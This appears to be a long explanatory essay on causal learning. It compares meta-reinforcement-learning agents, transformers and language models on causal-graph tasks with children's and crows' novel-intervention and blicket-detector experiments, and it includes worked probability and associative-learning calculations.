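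### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose the hidden variable affects nothing, and the four visible variables follow these rules:

- A = noise
- B = A + noise
- C = −B + noise
- D = −B − C + noise

The quiz forces C to −5. This has no effect on A or B, which stay around 0, while D averages 0 + 5 = 5. An agent that knows this should pick D.

The correlations favour a different choice. When C is low without anyone forcing it, this is usually because B is high. Each variable adds the same amount of noise, so C's variance has three equal parts. Two of them reach C through B, and one of those two originates in A. Seeing C at −5 therefore suggests that B is about 2/3 × 5 = 3.33 and A about 1/3 × 5 = 1.67. A high B also lowers D, to −3.33 + 5 = 1.67.

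| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value when C is seen at −5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Expected value when C is forced to −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A chooser guided by correlations picks B and earns about 0, while one guided by consequences picks D and earns about 5.

If we delete the arrow from B to D, the two predictions for B still differ, but D is now worth 5 under either prediction, so both choosers pick it. So even when the forced variable has a cause, the quiz separates the two accounts only if the difference in predictions changes which variable looks best. Dasgupta and colleagues sorted their test cases by whether the forced variable had a cause, but sorting them by whether the two choosers would pick different variables would have given a sharper comparison.

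### Learning from observations alone

In Experiment 1, the agents could not intervene. The most successful one could pick a variable and see likely values of the others when that variable happened to be 5. In the example, picking C would show B near −3.33, whereas intervening on C would leave B near 0. This observing agent therefore received only correlational information, although it could choose which correlations to look at.

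The key control was the chooser described earlier, which uses the exact correlations but no causal information. In the example, it would pick B. The observing agent had only four noisy samples, yet it earned significantly more than this control (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). Dasgupta and colleagues found the advantage only in cases where the forced variable had a cause. We would expect this if the agent had causal knowledge, because only in those cases can causal and correlational knowledge lead to different choices.

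*Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by much of the same team, divides the cases further. When the forced variable had a cause, the observing agent beat the baseline only if there was no hidden confounder. This is also expected, because a hidden confounder generally makes interventions necessary.

One clue that could let the agent learn an arrow's direction from observations is that the noise is equally large for every variable. Suppose A causes B with weight 1. When A is at 5, B is also about 5, but when B is at 5, A is only about 2.5, because half of B's variation is its own noise. An agent could learn from many training graphs to identify an effect by its full-strength response and a cause by its weaker one.

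This clue would fail if the noise levels were different. If A's noise had three times the standard deviation of B's, seeing B at 5 would suggest that A is about 4.5, and cause and effect would look nearly alike. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that when the noise is fixed, the structure of a linear graph can be recovered from observations alone. In their version of the task, they drew a new noise level for each variable in every episode. The 2019 agents could have relied on the noise, though nobody has shown that they did.

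### Learning from interventions

In Experiment 2, the agent could force variables to +5 itself. This intervening agent earned more than the observing agent overall, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The advantage was clear (p = 10⁻⁵) when the forced variable shared a hidden confounder with another variable, which is where interventions should help most.

The two papers disagree about the remaining cases. The first reports that the intervening agent did better only where there was a hidden confounder. The second reports that it also did better without one, and came close to the best possible score in both kinds of case. Some of the observing agent's shortfall may have been unavoidable, because several graphs can fit the same observations and the ceiling in these experiments was a chooser that knew the true graph. *Estimating Interventional Distributions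 with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (Dhir and Requeima, 2025) trains a transformer to predict the results of an intervention by averaging over the graphs that fit the observations. Such a predictor would be a fairer ceiling for an agent that can only observe.

In both experiments, agents that chose which variables to examine earned more than agents that examined variables at random. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this as skill in designing experiments, but a simpler habit could explain it. With four visible variables and four steps, an agent that tries each variable once always sees the effect of forcing the one that comes up in the quiz. An agent that picks at random misses that variable with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. The comparison shows that the agents learned not to waste steps, but not that they chose each intervention in light of earlier results.

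*CORE* (2024) makes a similar comparison with a reinforcement learning agent that has to output the causal graph. On graphs with four variables, an agent that learned where to intervene recovered the graph significantly better than one that intervened at random. The random agent still did reasonably well, with about 2.3 errors per graph.

### A shortcut that the switch to −5 leaves open

Switching from +5 to −5 stops an agent from simply repeating its earlier choice, but the agent can still reverse the sign of a result it remembers. The effects in these graphs are all linear and the variables average zero, so apart from noise, forcing a variable to −5 produces the same values as forcing it to +5, but with opposite signs. In the worked example, forcing C to +5 puts D at about −5. An agent can remember this, flip the sign, and pick D in the quiz without knowing anything about the arrows. Dasgupta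 and colleagues acknowledge this in the later paper and suggest it as a reason why interventions were easier to learn from than observations.

The same trick of flipping signs would not have helped in Experiment 1. When the observing agent observes C at +5, it sees B near −3.33 and D near −1.67. Flipping the signs makes B look best, which is the mistake the correlational baseline makes. So although the intervening agent earned more, the observing agent's result is better evidence that a network can combine several observations into a causal conclusion. The intervening agent may have learned only a table of what happens when it forces each variable. Such a table is real interventional knowledge that no purely correlational account explains, but it is not a causal graph.

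A supplementary experiment used non-linear graphs, in which each effect is proportional to X + X². This breaks the sign flip but makes the original shortcut viable again. With a weight of 1, forcing X to +5 gives an effect of 30, and forcing it to −5 gives 20. Both are positive, so an agent that picks whichever direct effect was highest before will usually be right.

Forcing two variables at once can rule out both shortcuts. In the worked example, suppose the quiz sets B to +5 and C to −5, and the agent can pick D or take a sure 2.5 points. An agent with a table of single interventions would remember that D was about 0 when it forced B to +5, and about −5 when it forced C to +5. Because C is now −5, it would flip the sign of the second result, add the two to get 5, and pick D. But D is worth −5 + 5 = 0. Forcing B to +5 already puts C at about −5, so forcing C there as well changes almost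 nothing, and the agent has counted C's effect twice. An agent that knows the graph can work out D's true value and takes the sure points.

Lampinen and colleagues control for the shortcut by including it as a baseline. Their task also has five variables. The agent, a transformer that learned by imitating an expert, first tries interventions of +4 or −4 and then has to make a named variable as high as possible. One baseline picks the intervention that changed this variable most, and reverses its sign if the variable decreased. Two others use only correlations. The agent's choices matched the best possible ones significantly more often than they matched those of any baseline.

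The agent's advantage over the sign-flipping baseline may arise partly because, in most of the graphs, a negative total shrinks to a fifth of its size. Suppose A affects the named variable with weight −2 and B with weight 1. Setting A to +4 lowers the variable by only 1.6, and setting B to +4 raises it by 4, so the baseline picks B, even though setting A to −4 would raise the variable by 8. An agent could get this right by multiplying every drop by five before comparing, which doesn't require a causal graph. In purely linear graphs, where the baseline's mistakes come only from noise, the agent's advantage was smaller but did not disappear.

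### How new the test graphs were

The 408 test graphs are less than 1% of the 59,049 possible graphs. Each graph has 20 near neighbours, made by changing one of its ten weights to either of the other two values, and most of a typical test graph's neighbours were probably available in training. The held-out test therefore rules out memorised answers to particular graphs, but it does not show what an agent would do with a kind of causal relation it has never met.

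Dasgupta and colleagues also tried six-variable graphs, of which there are about 14 million. The agents ranked in the same order, with those that could intervene ahead of those that could only observe. Memorisation is even less plausible with that many graphs, but the training and test graphs were still built in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues set a harder test by holding out a causal link. In training, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so it could not treat D and E as interchangeable with a pair it already knew. It still earned close to the maximum reward.

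This success depended on variety in training. The main experiment allowed 1,277 arrangements of arrows. With 428, the agent still did fairly well on the new link, though less well than before. With 195, it performed poorly and showed signs of overfitting, getting better on the training graphs while getting worse on new ones. In another experiment, agents trained on linear graphs earned over 75% of the maximum on non-linear ones. So this kind of learning can extend somewhat beyond the training family, but a test result needs to be read alongside how many structures the agent saw in training and how they differed from those in the test.

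Research on causal discovery, which aims to recover a graph from data, supports this caution. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (2024) examines a transformer that learns the task from examples, and finds that it should be expected to fail when the mechanisms or the noise are of a type not seen in training. This is because different graphs can produce identical data, so any method needs assumptions to choose between them, and a trained network gets its assumptions from its training data. *DAG-FM* (2026) reports better results than other trained networks on unfamiliar kinds of graph, mechanism and noise. That is progress, but its network may still do worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

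The 2019 task also made it unusually easy to intervene. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) describes it as a simple setting in which the agent observes the causal variables directly and can intervene on them strongly. Each action intervenes on exactly one variable. The agent never has to discover what the variables are, or how to change one without disturbing another, as it would if its only actions were ordinary movements.

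### Transformers and language models

In the recent study most similar to the 2019 one, the network predicts text and takes no actions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer on strings in an artificial language. The strings concerned 59,049 causal systems, each with four variables. Some gave noisy results of interventions. Others gave correct answers to questions that combined something observed with up to two forced variables. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included intervention results but no answers to these questions.

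The transformer answered questions about those 1,000 systems with an average error of 0.016, practically the same as for the others (0.017). Always guessing the average answer gave an error above 2. Flipping signs would not have worked, because the systems include constant terms and the forced values vary. If D = 1 − C, for example, forcing C to +5 makes D −4, and forcing it to −5 makes D 6.

However, each of the 1,000 systems had a four-letter code, and the network saw data under every code throughout training, so it could store what it learned about each system in its weights. Only the combination of system and question was new. The 408 graphs were themselves new to Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, which had to learn each one in four steps with their weights frozen. The older result is therefore better evidence that a network can work out an unfamiliar system, while the newer result is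 better evidence that a network can apply a general method to a system it has already learned.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also tests prediction, with sequences generated by a common cause and its two effects. In one of three settings, the experimenters excluded cases where the cause appears after both effects from training. The networks' error on these cases was about ten times their overall error, but still far below a random baseline's.

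Large language models also differ in that they are not usually trained on thousands of episodes of the same task. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, did train some on causal systems written as computer programs, with nonsense words for the variables, and this improved the models' answers about unfamiliar medical systems and systems described in ordinary language. The models received each system in full, so the study tests whether they can use a known causal model rather than discover one. Its scoring improves on the 2019 quiz because a language model must predict every variable. In the quiz, an agent picks only the highest of three unforced variables and will sometimes be right by luck, so its choices have to be averaged over many episodes.

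*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could discover the causal graph of an unfamiliar linear system with four to seven variables. Each model received a small table of observations and could make a limited number of interventions before submitting a graph. The main score combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, while random graphs scored 23.6%. A standard statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%.

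Interventions helped the 2019 agents but did not raise these models' scores. Without interventions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.6%, almost the same as with them. The benchmark's causal systems had no hidden confounders, so it leaves out the cases where interventions helped most in 2019. In some settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have got arrows right from the observations and then changed them after intervening.

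These scores cannot be compared directly with the rewards in the 2019 quiz, because submitting a graph and making a good choice are different tasks. In the worked example, an agent that left out the arrow from A to B would lose marks for its graph but still pick D. An agent with only a table of intervention results could also pick D, but would have no graph to submit. To compare language models with the earlier agents, an experimenter could keep the systems from Deb and colleagues' benchmark and add a hidden confounder to some of them. Instead of submitting a graph at the end, the model would choose a variable and receive its value as the reward.

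## Learning by watching and then acting

In 1997 the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a tree and fruit fall to the ground. They thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape, having only watched the wind, then shook the branch itself. Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues quote this passage in *Just do it?* (2010) and base an experiment with children on it.

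An ape could easily learn that moving branches predict fruit. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) point out in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* that an animal could learn by association alone to search under fruit trees when the wind blows. To search there, the ape only needs to know that P(fruit | branch moves) is high. Shaking the branch is worthwhile only if P(fruit | do(branch moves)) is high, and the ape can't be sure that it is, because it has never moved the branch and the wind might knock the fruit down directly. But shaking a branch takes little effort, so an ape that thought the movement might be the cause would have good reason to try.

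The novel-intervention test recreates this situation. The subject sees an effect follow an event that nobody intended, and must then produce the effect by an action that nobody has rewarded or demonstrated. An animal that only repeats rewarded actions (operant conditioning) has no reason to perform this one. An animal that imitates has nobody to copy, and one that has only learned to predict the effect should wait for it to happen.

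### A block that moves by itself

In the experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, children watched a block slide along a track, apparently by itself, and touch a second block. A toy plane connected by a wire to the second block then lit up and spun. A hidden assistant controlled everything. After four repetitions, the blocks touched again but the plane stayed off. Sixteen of 18 toddlers (about two years old) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (about four) looked at the plane anyway, so both groups had learned to predict that it would turn on when the blocks touched.

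The experimenter then gave each child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Within a minute, 10 of the 16 preschoolers who had learned the prediction moved the block to the other one, but none of the 16 toddlers did. The plane stayed off throughout, so no child could discover the answer by luck.

The toddlers could make the movement. When the experimenter pushed the block most of the way and handed it back, 14 of them completed it. None of the 14 then looked at the plane, although they had looked when the block moved by itself. Bonawitz and colleagues use looking at the plane as their main measure, because a child may push two blocks together just for fun. By this measure, 14 of the 16 preschoolers passed.

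The look matters because toddlers can move the block without then looking at the plane. In a later condition, the experimenter drew attention to the block without mentioning causes, and 6 of 16 toddlers moved it to the other block without prompting, but only one of the 16 then looked at the plane. When she said "the block can make it go", 8 of 16 looked in one version and 10 of 16 in another. Toddlers also did better when a hand seemed to move the block, and when the plane was plugged directly into the second block. These comparisons are between separate experiments, and the researchers did not assign children to them at random, but the differences are large.

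### Crows and two-year-olds

Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, gave the same puzzle to two-year-olds and to New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. A clear box contained a platform with a reward on it, meat for the crows and a marble for the children. The platform turned and released the reward if a small plastic block fell on it.

On observation trials, the block lay on a ledge inside the box with a second reward attached. When the subject grabbed this reward, the block accidentally fell onto the platform and the subject got both rewards. On test trials, the block lay in front of the box with nothing attached, and the subject had to pick it up and put it through the correct one of six holes. The subject had previously got rewards by pulling or pushing the block, but never by lifting it and putting it through a hole.

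Five crows each had 100 observation trials and 100 test trials. They got the food on every observation trial, but never put the block into the box in any of the 500 test trials. All five touched the block in their first ten test trials, and three picked it up, but none touched it in their last ten. Three other crows learned to put the block in, after 112 trials on average, when the experimenters rewarded each small step towards it, so the task was within a crow's physical ability.

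Of the 22 children, 16 solved the puzzle. One did so before seeing an observation trial, so the researchers left that child out of further analysis. The other 15 needed about three test trials on average. Of the 14 the researchers had on video, nine used only the correct hole. Guessing would have led two or three of the 14 to choose it first. The remaining five tried a wrong hole first and may have succeeded by trial and error.

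These children were the same age as the toddlers who failed to use the sliding block. But here the block hit the platform directly, and the child's own hand started the sequence. Toddlers did better with the plane under similar conditions, which also make the puzzle easier than the ape's.

The six holes control for random insertion, but not for a child putting the block back where it usually was. The correct hole was just above the ledge where the block lay on every observation trial, so such a child would have solved the puzzle without knowing what the block did to the platform.

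### The dispute over the crows

*Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* (Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues, 2015) argues that Taylor and colleagues drew their conclusion too early. Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids* (2017), gives the argument in more detail. The argument relies partly on a 2009 experiment by von Bayern and colleagues, in which New Caledonian crows learned to push down a platform with their beaks to get food. When a tube put the platform out of reach, the crows dropped stones onto it, which they had never done before.

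Taylor and colleagues don't count this as evidence of learning by observation, because the crows had felt their own beaks move the platform. In their own experiment, the crows had to learn from watching one object move another. Jacobs replies that it is unclear why feeling should count differently from seeing, since an animal can form associations from either. The crows in the 2014 study also started the sequence themselves, so neither experiment tested observation alone. This seems right, but it weakens the evidence from the children who succeeded as much as the evidence from the crows.

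Jacobs also reports an unpublished near-replication with the opposite outcome. Crows took food from the mouth of a tube, which made a ball fall onto a platform and release more food. Four of five birds learned this within 35 trials. The experimenters then put the balls on the ground. All four birds put at least one ball into a tube, one of them on the first trial and the slowest on the seventh. However, all four tubes in the box released food, so this version had no wrong holes to show whether the birds were inserting balls at random.

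A crow that drops stones onto a platform to get food may not understand why this works. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) describes three possibilities. The crow may use the stone to extend its reach and let go when the stone is too short. It may have learned to associate touching the platform with its beak with getting food, and generalised this to other objects. Or it may understand that contact makes the platform collapse. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reports that the crows in the 2016 study did not prefer heavy objects to ones too light to trigger the platform. This counts against an understanding of force, but any of the three possibilities could explain it.

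Taylor also warns against relying too much on negative results. For example, animals did much better on the trap-tube task when they could pull the food towards them with a tool instead of pushing it away. The 500 failures are therefore strong evidence about how crows deal with this particular box, but weaker evidence about whether they can learn from observation.

### What an accident can reveal

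Watching can reveal causes when something outside a system, such as wind, disturbs it. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) demonstrates this with three flashing lights. In one system, light 1 sets off light 2, which sets off light 3. In the other, light 1 sets off both light 2, after one step, and light 3, after two. If only light 1 starts a sequence, both systems flash in the order 1, 2, 3, and an observer cannot tell them apart.

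Now suppose a random disturbance switches on light 2 alone. Light 3 then turns on in the first system but not in the second. The disturbance has the same effect as an intervention, although the observer did nothing.

Lansdell used meta-reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to watch blurred images of the lights and choose which system had produced them. The network learned the task in a few thousand trials when a colour marked the disturbances, and in about 50,000 when they were unmarked. It did not learn the task when there were no disturbances.

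### Lansdell's escape room

Unlike naming the right system, Lansdell's second task, the escape room, requires the agent to change something. The room is a five-by-five grid with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. One button, chosen at random for each trial, opens the door for five steps.

For the first 20 steps, the agent can only watch a white object bounce between the buttons. The object sometimes hits the correct button, which opens the door. A green signal then appears, and the agent has ten steps to move a grey object of its own, starting from a random square. It earns a reward if it reaches the open door, so it must press the correct button first. The network succeeded on a high proportion of trials after about 200,000 training trials.

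An agent that only imitated the white object would fail, because the white object travels only between buttons and doesn't go on to the door. The agent also can't move diagonally, as the white object can, and it has half as many steps and starts somewhere else. To earn the reward, it has to take one fact from what it saw and use it on a different route.

Lansdell chose ten steps so that the agent could not try every button in turn, but it may have time to try two. If the buttons and the door are in the middle of their walls, any two of the four are four steps apart. From 21 of the 25 squares, the nearest button is at most two steps away, so an agent that ignored what it had seen could visit two buttons and still reach the door in 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 steps. From the other four squares, it could try only one. Its overall success rate would be (21 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3) / 25, or about 61%. A high success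 rate is therefore less impressive than it would be if guessing worked only a third of the time. A simple control would be to hide the first phase and measure how often the agent still escapes.

The escape room also fails the novel-intervention test's requirement that the agent has never been rewarded for the action. The agent has not been rewarded for pressing the button within the trial, but over 200,000 training trials, each button was correct about a third of the time, and the agent was rewarded for going to the correct button and then to the door. In this respect, it is more like the three crows that learned through rewarded steps than the five that had to invent the action. One way to meet the requirement would be to make the left button incorrect in every training trial and correct in some test trials.

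### A simple rule that earns the same reward

An agent could also solve the escape room with the rule "go where the object was when the door opened, then go to the door". The object is always at the correct button when the door opens, so an agent following this rule earns the same reward as one that knows the button opens the door. The agent may not need to watch the door, because the white object turns red when it reaches the correct button. If the rule applies to any location, the agent also passes the test with the left button.

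If each button had its own colour, swapping the buttons' places after the watching phase would defeat this rule. But a similar rule, "go to the button the object was touching", would still work. To defeat all such rules, the experimenter needs a confounder that makes the object visit one button when the door opens for another reason.

Suppose a lamp sometimes flashes, and each flash both draws the object to the top button and opens the door. The top button itself does nothing. The left button works half the time, and the bottom one never works. The object no longer changes colour, and the agent watches for long enough to see 30 visits:

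| Button | Visits with a flash | Door opened | Visits without a flash | Door opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The door opened on 80% of visits to the top button and 50% of visits to the left one, so an agent that goes by the object's position will choose the top. But without a flash, the top button never opened the door. If the lamp flashes as often during the acting phase as before, going to the top button opens the door only 8 times in 30 (27%). Going to the left button opens it at least 37% of the time, because that button works in half of the 22 cases without a flash. An agent that understands the lamp's role will therefore go left.

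A screen should hide the lamp during the acting phase. Otherwise, an agent could still rely on a correlation alone, by seeing that there is no flash and remembering that the door never opened at the top button without one. The agent should also have time to reach only one button.

The rooms with lamps should be held out for testing, because an agent trained on them enough could learn another fixed rule, which is to disregard any opening that follows a flash. But an agent trained only in Lansdell's original room has never had a reason to distinguish causes from coincidences. It would be fairer to train it on rooms with several other kinds of misleading coincidence before testing it with the lamps.

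### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn to experiment without acting during training. They trained a transformer only on records in which an expert intervened on each variable in turn and then chose the best way to raise the target. The transformer later used a causal link that was absent from its training data.

The researchers also trained and tested agents that either could not experiment or could only observe passively. These agents earned much less reward, so the original agent's success depended on what it learned from its own interventions during the test.

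Intervening on every variable in a fixed order is easy to copy. A harder version had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. The researchers kept some sets of five out of the training records. Given one of these sets, the agent usually intervened once on each marked variable and on none of the others, so it had learned a way of choosing experiments that it could apply to unfamiliar combinations.

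A more visual task used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature counted. In three practice trials, it could experiment by using a magic wand to change one feature of an object and then checking whether picking the unique object brought a reward. In the final trial it had no wand, and a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned from an expert's records succeeded with new combinations of features. They also succeeded when all three experiments were of a more difficult kind, although their training episodes had included at most two such experiments.

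### The role of explanations

In this task, the agents learned much better when training also required them to predict short explanations, such as a sentence identifying shape as the feature that mattered. In another experiment, the correct object during training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. They later chose the object that was unique in whichever feature was described by the explanations they had learned to predict.

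Lampinen and colleagues also gave a written version of the task to a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example episodes in which two of the three features mattered at different times, followed by a new episode in which the third feature mattered. The model could solve the new episode when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they left both out. On average, either one alone helped, and the two together were more reliable. The researchers had selected the best of ten prompts for each condition, using only episodes about the two familiar features.

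Similarly, hearing a sentence about what the block could do made toddlers in the toy plane experiment more likely to expect an effect from their own action. In both cases, though, the words supplied part of the causal knowledge. Success with explanations therefore shows that the subject can use a causal statement, but not that it can find the cause from the events alone.

The records in these experiments also contain much more than the ape saw. They show an expert's interventions and the results, so although the learner is passive, the data are not purely observational. Ortega and colleagues describe a self-delusion that arises when the expert has hidden knowledge. These records avoid it because they include the experiments the expert used to find out how the system worked, so the learner could see nearly everything that the expert's final choice depended on.

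Language models are also trained on many descriptions of experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could teach them strategies for discovering causes. Today's language model agents are a poor test of that suggestion, because they have usually had further training on the results of their own actions.

### From videos and logs to action

A video shows what changed, but not which actions a viewer could take to produce the same change. Lansdell suggests that an agent could learn which of its own actions lead from one scene to the next, then use this to infer what it could have done in the scenes it watched.

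A strict novel-intervention test for such an agent would separate the two kinds of learning. The agent would first learn to predict videos of escape rooms in which objects drift into buttons by accident. It would then practise moving in an empty room, without buttons or a door. Finally, the experimenter would put it in a room with the door shut, a goal outside, and time to reach only one button. Because the agent would never have received a reward for pressing a button, the test would avoid the main weakness of the original escape room. The agent would have to combine its knowledge of rooms with its knowledge of its own movements, and the experimenter could use rooms with the hidden lamp to check whether it had identified the cause.

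The same test would work for a language model agent that learns from logs. Suppose the log of an invented machine shows that the pressure recovers when a valve slips shut by accident and, more often, when the room cools, which also turns off an alarm. The agent then gets two controls that do not appear in the log, one to close the valve and one to silence the alarm, and can use only one of them. If it chooses based on how often each event accompanied a recovery, it will silence the alarm.

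## Backward blocking in children, and the rival explanations

Suppose someone falls ill after eating prawns and mushrooms, then falls ill again after eating prawns alone. The mushrooms now look less suspicious, even though the second meal didn't include them. Psychologists call this backward blocking. A person first sees A and B together produce an effect, then learns that A alone produces it, and so becomes less confident that B is a cause. Psychologists have tested children for backward blocking with a machine called a blicket detector, which researchers have since adapted for artificial systems.

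### The detector and its trials

*A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) describes the detector as a wooden and plastic box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are placed on it. The experimenter tells the child that these objects are blickets and that "blickets make the machine go". A hidden assistant controls the box, though neither children nor adults guess this. Blickets look no different from other blocks, so a child can identify them only from how the machine responds. In the standard version, the detector is disjunctive, meaning that one blicket is enough to light it.

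| Trial | What the child sees | What follows about B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | B alone lights the machine | B is a blicket |
| Indirect evidence | A and B light it together, then A alone fails | B is a blicket |
| Screening-off | A alone lights it, B alone fails, then both light it together | B is not a blicket |
| Backward blocking | A and B light it together, then A alone lights it | B may or may not be a blicket |

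Some papers call the indirect-evidence trial "indirect screening-off", but here screening-off means only the third kind of trial, where the effect appears with B only when A is also present.

### What a careful reasoner would conclude

The evidence in backward blocking doesn't settle whether B is a blicket, so the right answer depends on how common blickets are. Suppose one block in six is a blicket, and an experimenter draws 36 pairs of blocks at random. On average, 25 pairs contain no blicket, in 5 pairs only A is a blicket, in 5 only B is, and in one pair both are. If A and B light the machine together, the pair must be one of the 11 with a blicket. B is a blicket in 6 of those 11, so the probability that B is a blicket is 0.55. If A then lights the machine alone, the 5 pairs in which only B is a blicket are ruled out. B is a blicket in one of the 6 remaining pairs, so the probability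 falls to 0.17.

When five blocks in six are blickets, the same evidence hardly changes anything:

| Share of blickets | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | B's probability after A and B together | B's probability after A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 5/6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 30/35 = 0.86 | 25/30 = 0.83 |

In general, if each block is a blicket with probability p:

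P(B is a blicket | A and B light it) = [p(1 − p) + p²] / [2p(1 − p) + p²] = 1/(2 − p)

P(B is a blicket | A and B light it, then A lights it) = p² / [p(1 − p) + p²] = p

The second result is the probability that a block the child has never seen on the machine is a blicket, because once A accounts for the light, the earlier trial gives no information about B. The drop from the first result to the second is (1 − p)²/(2 − p), which shrinks towards zero as blickets become more common. A child who reasons this way should therefore show strong backward blocking when blickets are rare and almost none when they are common.

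Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this calculation in *Bayes and blickets* (2011). Whether one block is a blicket must be independent of whether another is, and the machine must light up if and only if at least one blicket is on it. They call the calculation Bayesian because it uses Bayes' rule to combine the learner's prior beliefs with the new evidence.

### Screening-off and the request to make it stop

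Gopnik and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Gopnik, Sobel, Schulz and Glymour gave three- and four-year-olds a screening-off trial. Block A lit the machine, block B did not, and then both together lit it twice. The children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B 41%.

The children might have preferred the block with the better record, since the machine lit up all three times with A on it and two times out of three with B. The experimenters ran a control in which the blocks had the same records but were always tested alone. A lit the machine three times, while B failed once and then lit it twice. Children called B a blicket 81.5% of the time in the control. Because the success counts were the same in both conditions, they cannot explain why children called B a blicket so much more often in the control.

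The screening-off average combines very different results for three- and four-year-olds. *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities* (McClelland and Thompson, 2007) reports that three-year-olds called B a blicket 66% of the time and four-year-olds 16% of the time. Young children tend to answer yes to questions, so the researchers asked 30-month-olds to choose which of the two blocks was the blicket. The children chose A 78% of the time after screening-off and about half the time in the control.

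A child could answer all these questions by associating the word "blicket" with the light, without thinking that the block causes anything. To check this, the experimenters asked another group of three- and four-year-olds to intervene on the machine. The experimenter put B on the machine, and nothing happened. She removed B and put A on, and the machine started. She then added B next to A while the machine kept going, and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the machine by removing a block. Even so, 75% removed only A, 12.5% removed only B and 12.5% removed both.

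The control condition makes it unlikely that the children were only undoing whatever had started the machine. Events came in the same order, except that B also started the machine when it was on the machine alone. Placing A was still the last step that started the machine, so a child who was undoing that step would again have removed only A. Just 12.5% did this, while 50% removed both blocks.

Like the test in which preschoolers pushed a block to start a toy plane, this one requires an action nobody has demonstrated. The experimenter had given the children a hint by telling them that blickets make the machine go, but they still had to work out which block was the blicket and that removing it would stop the machine.

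### Revising a belief about an absent block

In a study published in 2004, Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik showed three- and four-year-olds two blocks lighting the machine together, twice. For some children, A then lit it alone, which made this a backward-blocking trial. For others, A failed, which gave indirect evidence that B was a blicket. Gopnik and colleagues report the results:

| | A called a blicket | B called a blicket | Child put B alone on the machine when asked to make it go |
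|---|---|---|---|
| A alone lit the machine | 99% | 31% | 19% |
| A alone failed | 6% | 100% | 84% |

The two groups had seen the same things happen to B, but they judged it differently because of a trial in which B never appeared. This is a problem for the best-known associative account of learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972.

Their rule gives each block a strength, V, for its connection with the light. After every trial, the strengths change according to how surprising the outcome was:

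change in V = learning rate × (outcome − total V of the blocks on the machine)

The outcome is 1 if the machine lights up and 0 if it does not. Each trial changes the associative strength of only the blocks on the machine. The change depends on the difference between the outcome and those blocks' combined prediction, so a block gains little if its partner already predicts the light.

Suppose the strengths start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.25. When A and B first light the machine together, the surprise is 1, and both strengths rise to 0.25. The second time, their total is 0.5, so the surprise is 0.5 and both rise by 0.125, to 0.375. If A then lights the machine alone, the surprise is 0.625 and A's strength rises to 0.53. If A fails to light it, A's strength falls to 0.28. B's strength stays at 0.375 in both cases, so the rule predicts the same answer about B from both groups of children.

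The rule does predict screening-off. With the same learning rate, A ends at 0.53 and B at 0.28, compared with 0.44 for B in the control. B gains less from the pair because A is already established as a cause when the pair appears. In backward blocking, the pair comes first, and the rule cannot revise B's value on the later trials where A appears alone.

### An associative rule that changes absent blocks

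In 1994 Van Hamme and Wasserman amended the rule so that the strength of a block missing from a trial also changes, in the opposite direction to that of a block that is present. Suppose the learning rate for a missing block is −0.125. When A lights the machine alone, the surprise is still 0.625, and B's strength falls by 0.08. When A fails to light it, the outcome is 0.375 lower than predicted from A's strength, and B's strength rises by 0.05.

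| | A | B, original rule | B, amended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A and B light the machine twice | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| If A alone then lights it | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| If A alone then fails | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The amended rule does not represent causes, yet it predicts lower belief in B after A succeeds than after A fails, as Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik found. The direction of the children's result is therefore evidence against the original rule, but it does not show that the children reasoned causally. Gopnik and colleagues themselves mention evidence of something like backward blocking in rats, in ordinary conditioning experiments.

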